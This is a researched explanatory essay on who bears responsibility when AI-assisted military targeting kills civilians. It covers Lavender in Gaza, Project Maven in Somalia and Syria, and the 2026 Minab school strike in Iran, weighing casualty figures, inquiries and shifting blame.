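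Casualty totals for Gaza cannot show how many deaths followed a recommendation by the Lavender software, because they include deaths from ground fighting and from strikes that people planned without AI. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that, as of that May, an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted some 53,000 deaths. On those figures about 83% of the dead were civilians, though the military disputed the figures and the database may have missed some militants.

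Küsters and Conradie (2026) point out in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that Israeli and American officers have the formal power to veto each AI-generated target, but argue that this oversight is not working as designed. For Gaza, they rely largely on existing journalism and legal commentary, so their paper adds an argument about institutions but little independent evidence of what reviewers did.

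No Israeli inquiry, prosecution or reprimand is publicly known to have concerned a target recommended by Lavender or the Gospel. The British group Action on Armed Violence reviewed 52 Israeli investigations into alleged misconduct that the media had reported up to June 2025, and found that 46 had closed without finding fault or had no reported result. The only prison sentence was for abusing detainees. Sariel did resign as head of Unit 8200 in September 2024, but over the unit's failure to prevent the Hamas attack.

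The clearest action connected to the technology came from a supplier, Microsoft, which cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025. The Guardian and its partners had reported that Unit 8200 stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, and sources had told them that the recordings helped officers prepare air strikes. Microsoft acted over mass surveillance, not over any particular strike.

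In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant on allegations including the use of starvation as a weapon and responsibility for attacks on civilians. The court's public summary places the alleged responsibility with state leaders, not targeting officers, and does not mention targeting software.

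### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

The evidence from Somalia consists of counts of strikes and deaths, with almost no testimony about how people reviewed targets. In November 2026 Airwars and the Intercept jointly published *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Shabibi (2026). Citing Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, he writes that the software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table gives the deaths per strike.

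| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher average toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to both, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but so could other changes.

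The most important of these was a rule change in March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, when President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, they could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, even someone who posed no threat to the United States, and with less vetting by other agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes.

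Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. An archived report in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* counts at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. The "before" period mixes 16 months under the strict rules with eight under the loose ones. A fairer test would compare those eight months with the eight after Maven arrived, though the numbers would be small.

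The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, using only reports that Airwars grades as fair or American forces have confirmed. The minimums in the table add up to 104 in just four years, so the comparison probably includes weaker reports. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, objects that Airwars has attributed some strikes to the United States because a source mentioned "international partners", which could mean another country. If sources used such phrases more often after 2017, the rise would look larger than it was.

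The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) acknowledges factors other than AI, although readers could easily take its headline as a causal claim. It calls measuring AI's role in civilian harm "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concludes more modestly that nothing in the data supports the claim that AI reduced harm. The figures justify that conclusion, but they are also compatible with a small benefit from AI that the looser rules outweighed.

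According to Manson, Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. They are also not comparable with Lavender's reported 90% accuracy, because Maven's models detected objects such as vehicles, while Lavender estimated whether a person belonged to an armed group.

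### The American response

Shabibi's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told him that its technology helps protect civilians and win wars in a "responsible, precise" way, but the quoted reply contains no figures.

The US military had long disputed how many civilians it had killed in Somalia. The Intercept (2020) reports that in early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids: a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. Airwars later counted five civilian deaths that American forces had confirmed.

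The El Buur strike happened four months after Maven arrived, but it is not publicly known whether the software played any part. The Pentagon's investigation, published by The Intercept (2023), showed that the team had argued over how many people were in the vehicle and had mistaken the woman and child for a man. It nevertheless found that the attackers had followed standard procedures. That finding left little basis for punishing anyone, although it could have led the investigators to ask whether the procedures were good enough.

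Future strikes will be harder to assess. Africa Command had counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

### A vehicle in Barisha

The public knows what Maven detected and what a person then decided in one American strike, carried out in Syria in October 2019 during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker in the vehicle, lost an arm, and the attack killed the two friends driving him home. The military rejected his claim that he was a civilian harmed by the strike, and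 never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander judged that its occupants were a threat, and was not simply confirming a machine's recommendation to kill. But without the detection, the car might have driven past unnoticed. A more sensitive detector gives people more chances to make this kind of misjudgement, even when every detection is correct.

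### Why no operator has become the scapegoat

If the Israeli officers' account is accurate, they could formally reject any target but had little time and no obligation to look for a reason to do so. Their superiors had much more control, since they chose the minimum Lavender score for a target, what reviewers had to check and how many bystanders a strike could kill. People made those choices knowingly, so the choices do not fit the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Human Rights Watch argues in its June 2026 briefing that an armed force cannot create time pressure by choosing a faster method and then use that pressure to excuse poor checking.

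An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target, as the unit expected, broke no local rule. Punishing that officer would raise the question of who had approved the practice. By contrast, when the Israeli army removed two officers from their posts after the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy, it could point to breaches of procedure.

Critics also need to connect a particular death with a recommendation and the person who approved it. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where Israel had used its tools. Maven's role in Barisha remained secret for more than six years, until Manson's book appeared in 2026. The operators Elish describes took the blame after famous accidents that people could investigate, whereas a family in Gaza or Somalia may not know that software was involved.

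Much of the public criticism has instead focused on the technology and the state. Abraham's headline called Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree", and an officer quoted by The Conversation described the Gospel as part of "a mass assassination factory". The officers who approved the targets are known only from anonymous interviews, so even readers who blame them don't know their names.

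## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, so Minab is the closest real test so far of who takes the blame when a strike planned with AI kills civilians. Officials, politicians and reporters have blamed Iran, human error, old intelligence, the software, senior commanders and the head of the Pentagon. The main published accounts do not name any targeting officer.

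### The attack and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards navy base, the intended target. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* recounts that bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning and school staff then phoned parents to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two small relatives, who said their own father was on his way. The first father heard the explosions ten minutes later.

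A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). The second missile hit the part of the building containing the prayer room, where some pupils had taken shelter. Just Security reports a third strike that probably landed nearby.

Sources give different death tolls. The New York Times (2026) gave an early Iranian figure in March, and Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cited Iranian state media.

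| Source | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times, March | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, April | 156 | 120 pupils, and an unborn child |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen's report, July | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars, updated October | 157 to 168 | At least 123, all 13 or younger |

Airwars has the most reliable figures because its researchers identified by name all 157 people in its minimum count and looked for sources independent of the Iranian government. The prosecutor's total, which he lowered from the 168 reported earlier, is almost the same. The state-media figure in Cohen's report is probably that earlier total, misreported as the number of children. Iran's government used the deaths heavily for propaganda, but the independent count shows that they were real.

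Early evidence about the weapon suggested that the United States was responsible. Verified video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base. The Iranians fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that they also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. An image from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a CNN investigation.

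Nobody changed the American target record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against recent material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

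One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but its entry in the database stayed the same.

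Like the Davis-Besse memos before Three Mile Island, the analyst's note described a danger correctly but did not reach the people who needed the warning. The note should have been easier to act on, because it required only a corrected database entry, whereas engineers had a real technical doubt about the remedy proposed in the memos. The military had also known since the Belgrade embassy bombing that an outdated database could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

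Someone outside the intelligence agencies could have found the school too. Albergotti (2026) notes in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that even a scan of Iranian business listings showed it.

### Warnings that the records were old

CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had been warned about old data before they approved the strikes. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

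Shortly before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to produce targets quickly. Staff therefore first updated the records on the most dangerous targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can also move. Many lower-priority fixed sites still had old records when the war began, and some of the information was ten years old.

It made sense to update the information on the launchers first. Approving the other targets without an update is harder to justify, because Central Command could have left them for later in the campaign. Planners had a reason to attack naval bases early, since President Donald Trump wanted to stop Iran's navy from interfering with shipping. But any gain from hitting this compound on the first morning has to be weighed against the few minutes needed to check a recent photograph.

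The commanders reportedly knew that the records were old, but not that one of the buildings was a school. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know this either. A general warning attached to many records is also easy to ignore, as the alarms were at Three Mile Island when more than a hundred went off at once. But unlike most of those alarms, which were of no use to the crew, the database warnings stated exactly what users should do.

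If CNN's sources are right, the commanders may also be more exposed than usual to a charge of dereliction of duty, because they themselves reportedly overrode a written instruction. A war-crimes case would be much harder to bring, because prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness.

### Fewer people to check

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, cut roughly 90% of the staff who worked to reduce harm to civilians, leaving fewer than 20 across the department. The figures come from Bloomberg's September investigation, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the administration. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

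If each target took ten minutes to review, ten reviewers could check 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one reviewer would need about four weeks. The order for an extensive assault did not come until the last days of February, so the one remaining person could have checked only a small part of the first day's list.

The cuts also affected the lists of places that the military must not attack. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in 2022, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating these lists. But he also said it was well known while he was there that the list was out of date. The analyst's note had gone astray about six years before Hegseth took over, so the cuts cannot have created the error, though they removed people who might have found it.

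The Pentagon was also short of staff to oversee its software. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, the month of the strike.

### Whether AI chose the school

Writers who say that AI "chose" a target may mean that the software proposed a site nobody had considered, ranked sites already on a list, or showed staff a site for approval without warning them of a problem.

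There is little evidence that software proposed the school as a target. The target record was already wrong by 2016, a year before the Pentagon founded Project Maven. Former officials told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a list the military built up over decades, and that AI was used mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Their account describes normal practice rather than anything they saw at Minab, but it fits the DIA's outdated label.

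Klare calls AI's role unclear, but he also writes, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times, however, said investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame and that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology".

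Accounts of the role of Anthropic's Claude differ in the same way. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder also reports that Claude suggested about that many. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in target selection.

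These descriptions may differ less than they seem to. If Claude searched thousands of existing files and helped decide which sites to attack first, writers could describe that as either generating targets or summarising documents. None of these accounts shows that Claude put forward the Minab site. A log of the first day's list would show whether it did, but the Pentagon has not released one.

The best-supported criticism of the AI is that Maven did not flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab. According to Erfan, Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected it to do so, and that Maven had cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. If the staff relied on Maven to flag such problems, they made an error of omission, a type of error that the military experiments on automation bias have hardly tested.

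CNN's report of alerts in the target-development platform is hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps the alerts concerned only the age of the records, while staff expected Maven to flag that this particular record no longer matched the satellite images. Or perhaps the people who saw the alerts were not the people using Maven. In either case, staff could have assumed the record had been checked because they saw no specific warning about it, while their commanders were dismissing the general warning.

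The headline of Albergotti's article says that humans, not AI, were to blame, but his argument is compatible with most of Bloomberg's. He thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake, because image-comparison software could have detected the new walls and entrance. However, he also says that reviewers would normally send a site for that comparison only if they had already noticed something odd.

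### What Palantir says it answers for

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is well supported, since the DIA supplied it. Whether Maven should have identified the deficiency depends on what Palantir had told its customer. If Palantir promised such a check in the training material, it would share the fault. If it clearly said there that Maven did not perform one, the fault would lie with the staff who assumed otherwise or with those who trained them.

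After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a repair of the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because this could discourage companies from making repairs.

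The Pentagon could also have asked for these functions before the war. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely request such features, "so they don't get them" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). That puts some of the responsibility on the buyer. Lewis also says that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, which weakens any claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

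Palantir has not visibly lost business over Minab. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record in March, giving it long-term status while the inquiry was under way. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that both Palantir and the Pentagon had declined to comment on how the system was performing in the war. By November, the company was selling its targeting technology with an emphasis on protecting civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

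### Who blamed whom

The explanation changed several times between March and September. The table gives the main public statements and leaks.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Where the speaker put the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Trump | Iran |
| 11 March | Officials, to The New York Times | Outdated data and "human error", probably not new technology |
| 18 March | Former officials and others, to Semafor | The people who gather intelligence and build target lists |
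| 7 July | Three sources, to CNN | Senior commanders who bypassed warnings |
| Mid-July | Trump, to Fox News | Possibly old intelligence or an American mistake, but he doubted that anyone could know |
| By 15 September | Representative Thomas Massie | Hegseth |
| September | Officials involved in the inquiry, to Bloomberg | Flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |

Trump first told reporters, without evidence, that the attack "was done by Iran", whose munitions he called inaccurate. Two days later he called the Tomahawk "very generic", but he also said he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the inquiry's result. In the summer he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." In the Fox interview in July he suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". Blaming the enemy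 had worked better after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, because Iranian gunboats had been fighting the ship, whereas the missile used at Minab was evidence against Trump's claim.

The officials' phrase "human error" recalls the headlines about Three Mile Island, where it meant a few people in one control room. In Albergotti's account, it covered thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and maintain lists, too many for readers to single out a culprit. The phrase did protect the technology, because officials largely ruled out AI less than two weeks after the strike, before the formal inquiry was complete. This fits Elish's argument that blaming people can shield a machine, but not the rest of her argument, which requires a particular operator to absorb the blame.

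In July, CNN's report placed the fault higher, with senior commanders, and Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, placed it with Hegseth. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), his resolution to impeach Hegseth cited the cuts to civilian-protection staff and the removal of senior military lawyers. In a letter that Cohen quotes, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded that Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, explain what had gone wrong.

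AI returned to the explanation in September, when Bloomberg reported that officials had named overreliance on it as one of several causes. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates this. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anyone, and its spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. The headline also suggests that the AI itself was at fault, although overreliance is something people do.

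Most of these accounts depend on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to protect their institutions. An intelligence analyst would have reason to say that commanders ignored warnings, a commander to say that the intelligence was bad, and Central Command staff to say that Maven was supposed to warn them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the sources had these motives, but the explanations are compatible enough that most of them could be true. The unchanged record, the analyst's lost note and the failure to verify old data appear in several accounts, so they are better supported than the claim about what staff expected of Maven.

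Erfan also writes that the UN found that the strike likely met the legal definition of a war crime. This finding puts more pressure on the United States, but a UN inquiry cannot convict anyone. The finding is also in tension with the view of many lawyers that an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not a war crime. If a finding of recklessness is based on the database warnings, the commanders who saw them face the most legal risk, rather than the officers who typed in the coordinates.

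### The inquiry that Central Command kept

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit. These indicated that the United States had probably hit the school. The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), he would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

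In April the general submitted his findings to Central Command, which had commissioned the inquiry and was still reviewing them in the summer. This resembles the army's usual 15-6 inquiry, in which the commander who orders an investigation also makes the final decision on its findings. Appointing an outsider protected the fact-finding from pressure, but the command whose officers had chosen the target still controlled the report. Cohen's sources said that the command let only a handful of officers see the witnesses' accounts, although officers still planning strikes could have learned from them.

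The military also left out the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. It had not begun by early July, and Cohen's sources considered this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, was later fired.

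A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay after April came from the need to study failures going back many years and through many layers. That is plausible for a mistake that began with a fence built around 2016. But Cohen's first source said the two reviews could have run at the same time, and the need for further study does not explain why Bloomberg's sources described the report as all but complete for months.

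In the summer, Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the report when the time was right. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told Pentagon staff it would not come out before the elections on 3 November, which suggests that the delay was due more to politics than to unfinished work. In late November, O'Connor found that the report was still unpublished.

After nine months, the Pentagon has not formally accepted that it hit the school, though it admitted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike within a month. Nine months is not long for a complicated investigation. The BEA took three years to investigate the crash of Air France 447, but it issued recommendations along the way.

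### Minab beside the accidents

Several features of the Minab case match the accidents, but the exceptions matter more for predicting who will be blamed.

| | Accidents | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | The Davis-Besse memos; airlines' reports of iced probes | The 2019 note; alerts about old records |
| First official explanation | Operator error at Three Mile Island; equipment trouble in the case of Air France 447 | Iran, then unnamed "human error" |
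| Performance of the machine | Mostly as designed | Apparently as designed, but relying on a wrong record |
| Operators' names | Public | Secret |
| Control of the findings | A presidential commission; an independent accident bureau | The command responsible for the strike |
| Families' route to court | Lawsuits or criminal trials against companies | Almost none against the US government |

Within five months of the strike, blame in the press had moved up to named senior commanders, while the French courts took almost 17 years to convict Airbus and Air France. The case against the commanders is less certain because it still rests on a few sources whose names and positions are not public, whereas the French judges had flight recordings, expert reports and two trials.

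Secrecy probably protected the targeting staff from blame. In the Uber case, a camera had filmed the driver looking down, so the public had a specific person and moment to blame. Nobody has published a picture of the officer who created the coordinates for Minab or reported how long that officer spent on them. The crew of the ship that fired the missile has attracted even less attention, perhaps because few people expect a sailor to check whether a target is a school.

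Repeated accidents did the most to move blame away from operators in civil cases, and there may be other strikes like the one on Minab. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and many lower-priority records were out of date when the campaign began. Finding similar strikes would require someone to go back and examine what was hit. Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, since a force that does not check cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. If the military investigates only the Minab strike, it could still treat it as a single unlucky error.

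A wrong entry stayed in a database for about ten years before the Minab strike, and the military had several chances to correct it. The strike was therefore not a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense, in which a failure spreads through a system too fast for anyone to follow. The military was rushed only in the last few days, and senior leaders had largely created that time pressure.

### Who could have prevented it, and who has paid

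Matthias's two conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control, suggest that the junior staff were mostly not responsible. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded it, which was probably all the job required. The officers who produced the coordinates could have looked for newer imagery, but they were under heavy pressure and the file looked normal. The ship's crew knew little and had little reason to ask.

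If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders come closest to meeting both conditions, because they knew the records were old and could have removed those targets from the first day's list. Hegseth knew he was cutting the staff who protected civilians, but not that this building was a school. Officials who had left the databases unconnected for years had time to fix them. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

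This makes a true responsibility gap unlikely, since several people appear to have had enough knowledge and control to prevent the strike. The strike looks more like a case of many hands, in which each person can blame someone else's omission. They can also blame the AI, but the reported facts do not require holding a machine responsible.

Of the four outcomes, blame on commanders and the state best fits the public criticism since July. The official record still fits blame on nobody, because the government has neither accepted fault nor said who was responsible. Critics have also blamed the software, but its maker has faced no visible penalty. Blame on the operator has the least evidence. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for compensation and, where appropriate, prosecutions. In the summer, neither Cohen's report nor the Associated Press reconstruction mentioned a penalty for anyone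 or a payment to the families. A penalty or payment could have come since, and a reprimand might stay private.

The unpublished report could change this. The investigator questioned service members involved in the strike and may have recommended penalties for some of them. If the Pentagon releases a version that describes an analyst's oversight in detail but deletes the passages about commanders and database warnings, the analyst could still end up with the blame.
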